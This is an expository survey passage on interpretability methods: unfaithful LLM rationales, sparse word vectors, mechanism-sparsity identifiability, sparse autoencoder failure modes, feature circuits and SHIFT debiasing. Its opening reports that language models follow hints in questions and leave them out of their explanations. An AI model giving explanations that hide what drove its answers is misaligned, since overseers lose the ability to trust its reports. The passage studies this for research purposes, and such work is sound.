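With large language models, a rationale is usually a few sentences the model writes about why it gave its answer, rather than highlighted words from the input. These explanations are also short, but nothing forces the model to base its answer on the reasons it gives. According to a review of earlier research in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), language models often follow a hint in the question and then leave it out of their explanation. Newer models trained to reason step by step also rarely reveal such hints, even when the hints clearly influenced their answers.

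*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a comparison in which measures of input words' influence were more faithful than the explanations language models gave when asked, and agreed better with rationales marked by people. The older approach of pointing to input words therefore still has some value, if an ablation test supports it.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gives a recent example of a spurious feature that written rationales fail to mention. It tested models that judge the quality of recorded speech. Changing the loudness of a recording changed the judgements, but the rationales checked for one of the models never contained words such as "loud" or "quiet", only comments on naturalness or quality in general. Repeated speech was a partial exception, but four of the models still mentioned it in only 5.7% to 27.9% of their rationales.

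A user who reads only one of these rationales cannot tell whether the judgement depended on the quality of the speech or on its volume. The experimenters could tell because they changed only the volume. The work does not conclude that all the rationales are false, since the models may really have represented louder speech as more natural.

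## Can sparsity find concepts that nobody has labelled?

The methods described so far select from an existing list, such as the attributes in a grid world or the words of a text. Nobody has such a list for the concepts inside a language model. A typical word embedding has 300 numbers, and each contributes a little to many meanings instead of standing for a single concept such as "food" or "medicine". A method that starts from these vectors must find the concepts and the associations at the same time, guided mainly by sparsity.

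### Word vectors with few active dimensions

Before large language models, researchers tried this on single words. They rewrote each word's embedding as a longer vector of mostly zeros, hoping that each nonzero entry would have a meaning. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) compared two such methods, SPINE and SINr.

SPINE starts from dense word vectors, here those of Word2Vec, an early and widely used embedding method. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In SPINE this layer is larger than the input, with perhaps 1,000 dimensions for a 300-dimensional vector. One term in the training loss penalises reproduction errors. Two others limit the number of active dimensions and push the values towards 0 or 1. After training, the values in the intermediate layer are the word's sparse vector.

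SINr builds word vectors without a neural network. It counts how often words occur near each other and makes a graph in which the words are nodes and the counts are the strengths of the connections. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of words that occur mostly with one another. Each community becomes a dimension, and a word's vector records how its connections are spread over the communities. A typical word has no connection to most communities, so most entries are zero. On the 100-million-word British National Corpus, SINr produced 8,454 dimensions.

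To see what a dimension means, one can list the words with the highest values on it. For the three strongest dimensions of "mint", Guillot and colleagues found these words:

| Method | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | scalar, tablespoon, vesicular, dystrophy | cube, geranium, Berowne, curiosities | polyunsaturated, misfire, margarine, methile |
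| SPINE | spoonfuls, parsnips, kebabs, preheat | onion, basil, yogurt, coriander | dial, screams, vibration, spadefoot |
| SINr | tbsp, oregano, diced, dijon | Gibson, gigged, charvel, Ibanez | minted, minting, hoards, coinages |

The strongest Word2Vec dimensions for "mint" make no sense to a reader, and the first is also the strongest dimension for "insulin" and "oxygen". Two of SPINE's dimensions for "mint" are about food. SINr's cover the herb, a list of guitar makers, and the making of coins. Guillot and colleagues attribute the guitar makers to the phrase "mint condition".

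The sparse vectors lose some accuracy. On one standard test, the similarity between Word2Vec vectors correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, compared with 0.65 for SPINE and 0.66 for SINr. Psychological experiments suggest that people can list or remember about ten features of a thing, so Guillot and colleagues made the vectors sparser still by keeping only the strongest entries of each and setting the rest to zero. Performance held up down to about 50 entries and fell at ten, though the vectors still retained a good part of the information. SINr's results improved at first, perhaps because its weakest entries were noise.

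### The word that does not belong

Lists of top words are easy to over-interpret, so researchers use a test called word intrusion. A person sees five words, four from the top of one dimension's ranking and one from the bottom half, and has to pick the odd one out. The odd word is easy to spot if the dimension has a clear meaning. Guessing at random is right 20% of the time.

Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, used this test on sparse vectors whose dimensions have names from the start. The method describes a dense vector v as a weighted sum of the embeddings of other words, choosing the weights s that minimise

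‖v − sB‖² + α‖s‖₁,

where B contains the embeddings of 3,000 common words. This is the lasso again, with words in place of measured features. Templeton handled grammar separately, with 11 extra vectors for properties such as being a noun or a plural. With α = 0.35, a word had about 20 non-zero weights on average. Leaving out the grammatical terms and the smallest weights, the result for one word was

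carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

In the intrusion test, three people answered each question. Their accuracy was as follows:

| Vectors | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (FastText) | 31% | 27–34% |
| Earlier sparse coding, with learned dimensions | 77% | 74–80% |
| Templeton's | 80% | 77–83% |
| Templeton's, with the dimension's name as a hint | 84% | 81–86% |

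Sparse coding made the dimensions far easier to read, but the choice between the two sparse methods mattered little unless people saw the hint. A simple classifier of film reviews was right 86.5% of the time with sparse vectors, compared with 85.4% with dense ones. But on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", accuracy fell from 88% with dense vectors to 20% with sparse ones.

A dimension can pass this test and still reflect only which words occur together. Anyone shown Gibson, Charvel, Ibanez, "gigged" and "parsnip" would remove "parsnip", but being a guitar is not part of the meaning of "mint". Templeton's equations mix links based on similar meaning with links based on co-occurrence. "Carbon" is linked to "nitrogen", which is the same kind of thing, and to "fossil", probably because of fossil fuels. "Churchill" is 0.84 "wartime" plus 0.36 "statesman". The largest term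 for "Coulson" is "hacking", presumably because newspapers often mentioned an editor of that name in reports on a phone-hacking scandal.

The penalty cannot separate these cases. It favours the shortest description of the dense vector, and that vector comes from training on which words appear near each other. If "mint" often appears next to guitar brands, a short and accurate description has to include guitars.

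In the film-review classifier, sparsity made a spurious feature readable but did not remove it. Most of the classifier's largest weights were on dimensions with obvious names, such as "dreadful" and "fabulous". The 24th largest was a positive weight on "shall", a dimension whose top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". It seems to measure a formal, old-fashioned tone, which Templeton suggests is rare in negative comments on the internet. The tone may well predict the verdict, but rewriting a review in that tone would not change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

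### When do the data determine the hidden concepts?

A dimension that people can interpret might still not be one of the concepts that generated the data. Identifiability means that the data and the stated assumptions determine those concepts, up to harmless relabelling. Without it, two models can fit the data equally well but learn different concepts.

Suppose a camera films a robot and a ball that move along a line without touching. A model sees only the images and has to describe each one with two hidden numbers. The two positions, R and B, would do. But so would u = (R + B)/√2 and v = (R − B)/√2, because anyone who knows u and v can work out R and B. Now suppose that the positions change from one image to the next by these rules, where the noise terms are independent, normally distributed and equally large:

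R′ = 0.9R + noise
B′ = 0.5B + noise

The same movements, written in terms of u and v, are

u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v + noise
v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v + noise

The new noise terms are also independent and equally large, so both descriptions fit the film perfectly. The first has two links between past and present and the second has four, so a penalty on the number of links selects the first, which uses the actual positions.

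Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, turned this idea into a theorem. A mechanism is the rule by which one hidden factor changes. The theory assumes that each factor depends on few earlier factors, or that each recorded action, such as a command to the robot, affects few factors. The sparse word vectors rely on a different assumption, that few factors are active at any moment. The model learns the hidden factors together with the graph of links between them, with a penalty on the number of links.

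The most general version so far comes from Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. It describes each observation as

xᵗ = f(zᵗ) + noise,

where zᵗ contains the hidden factors at time t and f is a smooth function that turns them into, say, an image. Different factors must produce different images, so that f can be inverted. There may be no more factors than observed numbers, and the model must know how many there are. Factors can influence each other only from one moment to the next, never within the same moment. The learned model has to reproduce the distribution of the data exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data, and its graph may not have more links than the true one.

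Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the influence of the past on the present varies enough from one situation to another. Without this assumption, the penalty can select the wrong variables. Suppose the rules for u and v in the example above were the true ones, because u and v are the positions of two objects that pull on each other. R and B would then be mixtures of the two positions, but they would still need only two links, so the penalty would select them. In a linear rule with constant noise, the influence of the past is the same everywhere, so the guarantee does not cover the robot and the ball. The penalty gave the right answer there only because the true rules happened to be the sparser ones.

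When all the assumptions hold and the graph has the right shape, the model recovers the factors up to permutation and a separate invertible transformation of each one. Each learned number depends on exactly one true factor, but the order, scales and names of the factors remain unknown. For example, the third number might be the robot's position measured from right to left on an uneven scale. A person still has to look at examples to find out what each number stands for.

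### One graph that passes and one that fails

The right shape has an exact definition, called the graphical criterion. Call the factors that influence a factor its parents, and the factors that it influences its children. Pa and Ch stand for these sets among the hidden factors, and Paᵃ and Chᵃ for the corresponding sets that involve actions. For every factor i, the criterion requires

(⋂ Pa(j), j in Ch(i)) ∩ (⋂ Ch(j), j in Pa(i)) ∩ (⋂ Chᵃ(ℓ), ℓ in Paᵃ(i)) = {i}.

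The first bracket contains every factor that influences everything i influences. The second contains every factor influenced by everything that influences i, and the third contains every factor affected by all the actions that affect i. Only i may be in all three. If another factor is also in all three, it has every link that i has, and the model can mix the two factors without adding links.

The main example in both works has a tree, a robot and a ball. The tree stands still, the robot stops when it hits the tree, and the ball bounces off both. Each object's position also depends on its own previous position.

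| Factor | Its parents | Its children |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball |
| Robot | tree, robot | robot, ball |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | ball |

For the robot, the first bracket includes the tree because the tree, like the robot, influences both the robot and the ball. The second bracket excludes the tree because the robot influences itself but cannot move the tree, and the first excludes the ball because the ball does not influence the robot. Only the robot is therefore in both brackets. The tree and the ball meet the condition in the same way, so the model can recover all three positions.

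Now suppose that the robot follows the ball. This adds one link, from the ball to the robot:

| Factor | Its parents | Its children |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball |
| Robot | tree, robot, ball | robot, ball |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | robot, ball |

The robot and the ball now have the same parents and the same children, so the criterion fails. The model still recovers the tree's position. For the other two objects, it may learn the sum and difference of their positions, or any other invertible mixture, because none of these requires more links than the true graph. Lachapelle and colleagues call this partial disentanglement. They also give a simple check that avoids the formula. A graph meets the criterion if every factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other.

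Actions can separate factors that the graph alone leaves mixed. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) shows that a true factor does not depend on a learned one if some action affects the true factor but not the learned one. Suppose a remote control moves a robot but not a ball. The model then recovers the robot's position, though its value for the ball may still contain some information about the robot's position. A second control that moves only the ball would separate the two completely. The model needs a record of which control was pressed, but not of which object that control moves.

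Pressing a control is an intervention, like painting a blue ball red in the earlier example, but here the intervention also helps to define the features. The penalty therefore works only if there are changes in the world that affect some factors but not others. The experiments in all three works used synthetic data, for which the true factors were known.

The theory does not apply directly to the inside of a language model. It requires at least as many observed numbers as hidden factors, but many researchers believe that language models represent far more concepts than they have neurons. The theory also relies on changes over time or on recorded actions, while the usual method for language models assumes that only a few concepts are active at once.

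### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that a language model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and that the activation at a word is the sum of the directions active there. At the word "Canada", these might include the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The paper also assumes that the directions are nearly perpendicular, which is how thousands of them can fit into a space with fewer dimensions.

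A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the sums. It turns an activation x into a long list of values a, one for each of its units, and then rebuilds x from them:

a = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W_dec a + b

The function σ sets negative values to zero, b and c are constants that training adjusts, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one unit. Together, these directions form the dictionary. In the original version, training minimises

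‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|,

the error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty on the active units. Some newer versions have no penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest values. BatchTopK, for instance, keeps a fixed average number per word. That average is the autoencoder's L0. The total number of units is its width, which can run into the millions.

Applying a sparse autoencoder to a language model's activations is close to what SPINE and Templeton did, except that they had one vector per word. The autoencoder takes the activation at each occurrence of a word as input, so "mint" in a recipe and "mint" in an advertisement for a guitar can activate different units.

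A theorem by Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, assumes the dictionary is already known. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions, a vector has at most one description with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active units. For μ = 0.1, the limit is 5.5 units. This guarantees the right description only if the dictionary is right, and the autoencoder has to learn the dictionary as well.

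The penalty can favour a wrong dictionary, because a single unit for "red ball" incurs a smaller penalty than separate units for "red" and "ball", as calculated earlier. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes earlier work in which an autoencoder may add a unit for "red triangle" to those for "red" and "triangle". In a related error called absorption, a unit seems to stand for cities in the USA but stays off for New York and Detroit, because these have their own units that already include the general concept. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but making the dictionary narrower leads to a different error.

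### A dictionary with too few units

Chanin and colleagues called that error feature hedging and studied it in the smallest possible case, where two perpendicular features generate the data and the autoencoder has a single unit. Ideally, the unit would represent one feature and ignore the other.

Suppose the features stand in a hierarchy, like "city" and "Paris", so that the second is active only when the first is. In one experiment, the first feature was active in 25% of inputs and the second in a fifth of those. A pure unit points exactly along "city". A mixed unit has a component of 0.97 along "city" and 0.23 along "Paris". Leaving out the constants b and c, the squared errors are:

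| Active features | Share of inputs | Pure unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City only | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| City and Paris | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixed unit introduces a small error for every other city but greatly reduces the error for Paris, so its average error is lower. In the experiment, the trained unit contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, which matches this calculation. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because a unit that includes some "Paris" is active for exactly the same inputs as a pure one.

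Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with other relations between the features:

| Relation between the features | What the unit learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | the first feature | none needed |
| Second active only with the first | the first plus some of the second | no improvement |
| Second more likely with the first, but sometimes alone | the first plus some of the second | removes the mixing if the correlation is weak enough |
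| Second less likely with the first | the first minus some of the second | no improvement |

The penalty fixed only the case in the third row. There, a mixed unit also responds when the second feature is active alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. In the fourth row, the unit contains a negative amount of the second feature, so that feature never activates the unit and there is no extra activity to penalise. With two units instead of one, the autoencoder learned the correlated and the anti-correlated features correctly. The hierarchical features would then be vulnerable to absorption.

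Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, then added 64 new units and continued training. If the old units had been hedging, they should lose the parts that now have their own units; otherwise, they should stay unchanged. The researchers measured how far the old units moved along the new units' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions.

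Hedging was much stronger in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 units or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 units, the largest size tested. In one case, a new unit responded to links to style sheets in the code of web pages, and the old unit that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use. This is consistent with a general feature having absorbed part of a more specific one, although the measure cannot show that either unit matches a concept in the model.

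Chanin and colleagues propose balancing the two errors against each other. They use a matryoshka autoencoder, which contains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This reduces absorption, but hedging occurs in the small dictionaries. Hedging adds some "Paris" to the "city" unit and absorption subtracts some, so they adjusted the weight given to the small dictionaries until the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, the result was nearly perfect. On Gemma-2-2b, weighting each dictionary about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several benchmarks. They could not explain why scores on a benchmark for removing spurious concepts were better with larger values. They do not expect one setting to suit every feature.

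### Too few active units

A dictionary that is wide enough can also learn the wrong units if too few may be active at once. Suppose "red" is active alone in 40% of inputs, "red" and "ball" are active together in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest. An autoencoder has two units but may use only one at a time. With the right units, "red" and "ball", it misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. With units for "red" and "red ball", the error is zero, so the limit on active units favours memorising the pair over learning "ball" as a separate feature.

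Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when two features sometimes occur together, an autoencoder restricted to one active unit gets its lowest error by mixing them. They also proved that training will not settle on the correct dictionary when L0, the number of active units, is too low, because mixing the features slightly always reduces the error.

An experiment with five features confirmed this. On average two were active, and the first feature correlated with the other four. The researchers started the autoencoder at the right dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8, slightly too low. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the units for the other four features each took on some of the first, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative. Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put it, a unit for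 French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

Their main experiment had 50 features with random correlations, of which about 11 were active at a time. They trained autoencoders with three settings:

| L0 in training | Learned features |
|---|---|
| 5 | every unit mixes several features |
| 11 | every unit matches one true feature |
| 18 | many units are right, others mix features |

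The sparsest autoencoder was therefore the worst. Correlated features misled it, as they can mislead the lasso.

Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error. At a low L0, this would lead them to choose the incorrect, mixed dictionary over the true one. With L0 limited to 5, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88.

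The starting L0 also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many features were still wrong at the end. It is therefore safer to start with too many active units than with too few.

### How many features are active in a real model?

The right L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to infer it from the dictionary. If many units contain parts of the same features, their directions should be similar. They therefore averaged the absolute cosine between every pair of units. In the toy model, this average was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

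They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a separate benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few units, the autoencoders did best at an L0 of about 200. A brief search of public autoencoders showed that many have an L0 below 100, even for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse.

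The figure of 200 is less certain than the 11 in the toy model. For Gemma-2-2b, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, which was enough to rule out very low values but not to identify the best one. Good classification results also do not prove that the units match the model's own concepts. There may be no single right value, because at an L0 of 750 some units seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, as if the setting were too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each unit, worked better at high values. In the toy model, they settled near the right L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

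The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoder only 25 units for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the units still mixed features, an effect called hedging, because the dictionary was too narrow.

An L0 of 200 would also make the list of associations for each word too long to read easily. Guillot and colleagues aimed for about ten active dimensions per word because people cannot keep many more in mind. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, describing one word in a small language model takes about twenty times as many, and cutting the list to a readable length during training would mix up the features on it.

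## Do sparse features reveal the associations a language model acts on?

A unit in a sparse autoencoder usually gets its label from the texts that activate it most. A unit that responds to European cities, for example, may be labelled "Europe". The label describes only what the unit responds to, and the unit may have no causal role in the model.

Intervening on a unit can show whether it affects the model's output as its label predicts. If the "Europe" unit is set to its Tokyo value while the model processes a question about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia. It should still answer that Parisians speak French, because the label has nothing to do with language.

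### Can one attribute change without the others?

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from these two requirements. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For example, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities.

In a typical test, the experimenters give the model Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". They also run the model on a second sentence, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and copy a feature's value from that run into the first. The cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes to the new value, here "Asia". The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values, so that "People in Paris speak" still leads to "French". The overall score is the average of the two.

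The sparse autoencoder in this test had 16,384 units and was trained on Wikipedia sentences. Its units are not labelled, so to find the ones that stand for "continent", Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to predict the continent from the units, and used the units with the largest weights as the feature. They compared this with several other methods, including distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the model's activations by directly optimising the success of the intervention. A multi-task version of that method also learns to leave the other attributes unchanged.

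| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | correct answers after interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task version | the same, for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

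An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50, with roughly 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, because the benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly. The autoencoder's scores of 48.6 and 46.8 are therefore poor evidence that it separated the attributes. It may have scored low partly because it replaces the activation with an imperfect copy, whereas the other methods convert the activation into features and back without loss.

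Distributed alignment search has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark tests with. Its higher score still suggests that Llama 2 keeps the attributes more separate than the autoencoder's units do.

All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. The results also depended on the layer. The isolation score for the country feature that the multi-task version found rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. When two attributes change together, the cause may therefore be the model rather than the method used to find them.

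### Finding the features behind one behaviour

A researcher can also start from a behaviour and look for all the units that contribute to it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using autoencoders for different parts of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They wrote each activation as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the reconstruction missed, so the model still computed exactly what it did before.

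They then estimated each unit's indirect effect on the model's output. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", let m be the model's log-probability for "are" minus its log-probability for "is". A unit's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the unit is set to the value it would have for "The teachers".

Running the model again for every unit would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used an approximation:

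effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the unit) × (change in the unit's value).

If m rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in the unit's value, and that value goes from 0 to 3, the estimate is 1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for all units at once. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the unit's two values. They kept the units whose average effect exceeded a threshold, and selected the connections between units in the same way. The result is a circuit, a small set of units and connections that should be enough to produce the behaviour.

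To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 100 nodes, counting both units and error terms, accounted for most of the preference in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. When they used ordinary neurons instead of units, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Removing only a few nodes from the circuit destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb.

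The error terms make this comparison less favourable to sparse units than it looks. A single error term can carry far more information than a neuron, and nobody can interpret it. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the model's main stream of activations, performance dropped severely. They also excluded the first third of the circuit from the check, because units there respond to particular words that differ between training and test sentences.

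Circuits small enough to inspect by hand explain less of a model's behaviour. An 86-node circuit in Pythia accounted for 21% of the model's behaviour on sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has". Some of its units detect whether "girl" is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the clause "that the teacher sees" and carry the noun's number to that point, where a third group makes "has" or "have" more likely.

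Circuits can also show that one behaviour depends on several associations. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped thousands of Pythia's predictions, and in one group the model continued a sequence, as in "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". The circuit for this group contained general units for counting upwards and narrow units that detect a repeated pattern, such as "A3" followed later by another "A", and copy the number. How to evaluate such automatically discovered circuits is still an open question.

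### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If a circuit contains the features that a model acts on, a person should be able to remove the spurious ones. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

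They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each language model and then took the following steps:

1. They computed the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, which had 67 units in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. They inspected each unit by hand, looking at the texts that activated it and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia units and 43 of the Gemma units irrelevant to profession, for example because the units promoted language associated with women.
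3. They set those units to zero.
4. They retrained the classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

Concept bottleneck probing, one of the comparison methods, gives the classifier only the similarity between a text's representation and each concept on a list. Two others used the balanced test data to choose which units or neurons to remove, an advantage that SHIFT did not have. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender, and the accuracy for the worst of the four groups. A classifier that does not use gender should match it about 50% of the time.

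| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random units removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
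| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Units chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The retraining used the same confounded biographies, but most of the information about gender was gone, so the classifier had to rely on what remained. Retraining made a large difference in Gemma because removing the units had also damaged the recognition of professions.

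The circuit contained units for gender and units for profession, and both helped to predict the training labels. A person identified the gender units as spurious based on the knowledge that being a woman does not make someone a nurse, not on the units' sparsity. If the classifier had been meant to detect gender, the same person would have kept the units that SHIFT removed.

Sparsity contributed a set of units that a person could judge and remove one at a time. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. Removing neurons worked poorly even when balanced data guided the choice, because the neurons most involved in gender also helped to recognise professions.

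Gender is a familiar bias, and its features are easy to recognise. A person might overlook a less obvious cue, such as a punctuation style that differs between two sources of text. Marks and colleagues also caution that people may label the same unit differently.

### Names, jobs and degrees

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a similar removal could reduce stereotypes in a language model without stopping it from recognising demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and had it assign a gender, race or level of education to each. A name often correctly indicates a person's gender, but linking a profession to a gender is a stereotype.

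They chose the units without human judgement and removed the top 100 in each layer. One method selected the units with the largest estimated effect on the answer, much as Marks and colleagues had done. The other selected the units whose activity correlated most strongly with a demographic label. They measured bias by how far the distribution of the model's answers departed from equal shares for gender and race, and from official US figures for education.

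For gender and race, selecting units by their effect worked better. Removing the units behind name–gender associations reduced gender bias about professions by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. The same procedure for race reduced bias by 34.2% but lowered name recognition by 2.1%. By contrast, removing the units that correlated with race in the profession task lowered name recognition by 14.5% and barely reduced bias.

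For education, by contrast, removing the units with the largest effect increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for nearly every profession. Removing the correlated units reduced bias by about 31%. A unit with a strong causal role can thus still be the wrong one to remove, perhaps because the model also needs it to give reasonable answers.

The most influential units mostly responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to explicit mentions of race or gender. This is a problem for any method that relies on labels, because someone inspecting these units, as in SHIFT, might well have kept them.

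### Describing an image in a few words

A dictionary made of words avoids the need to guess what each unit means. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP, a model that gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. SpLiCE works like Templeton's word equations, using the lasso to describe an image's embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings. Its dictionary contains 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. Unlike Templeton's method, it allows no negative weights, because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. Most images need only 5 to 20 words. For an image of a cow statue under a sign, SpLiCE's list of words began with "wedding sign", "cow", "shop logo" and "sweets". Bhalla and colleagues concluded that CLIP prioritized the writing on the sign.

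The researchers then averaged the weights over whole classes of CIFAR100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing in the top 50 was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed bikinis, underwear or partial undress.

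The link between "woman" and "swimwear" is therefore a real correlation in the data, but showing that a classifier trained on these photographs would rely on swimwear would require an intervention. The method also does not mark the link as spurious. For monarch butterflies, it listed "lilac flowers" alongside "butterfly", and nearly half the validation images contain purple flowers. Readers have to use their own knowledge to recognize that the flowers are not part of the butterfly.

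Bhalla and colleagues did intervene on another concept. In their sparse descriptions of celebrity photographs, they set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. For classifiers working from these descriptions, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The concept therefore had a causal role in the classifiers.

It is less certain how well the descriptions represent CLIP itself. Embeddings rebuilt from the chosen words were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors, although the word-based ones classified images much better. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the words mostly leave out information that has no meaning to people. If a classifier used that information, the list of words would not show it.

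### Readable features with no effect

Failures are hard to diagnose in natural language because nobody knows which features a model should have. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, therefore used three artificial languages with exact rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. They trained a small Transformer on each, and more than 99% of the strings the models produced followed the rules.

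Some units in autoencoders trained on these models had clear meanings. In the arithmetic language, an operator comes before its operands, so a model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. One unit was active exactly when a single expression was missing. In the English sentences, one unit was active only on adjectives.

Menon and colleagues then set the arithmetic unit to its largest value, zero or the negative of its largest value, and let the model complete unfinished strings. If the model relied on the unit, these changes should have made it stop too early or too late. In the four examples they give, the strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced that many at every setting. Changing the adjective unit also had almost no effect on the sentences.

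The models follow the rules, so they must keep track of this information. They may store it in several places, so that changing one unit is not enough to cause errors. But the unit's clear label did not predict the effect of changing its value. Menon and colleagues cite a test by Chaudhary and Geiger of factual knowledge in the language model GPT-2 small to support several of their claims.

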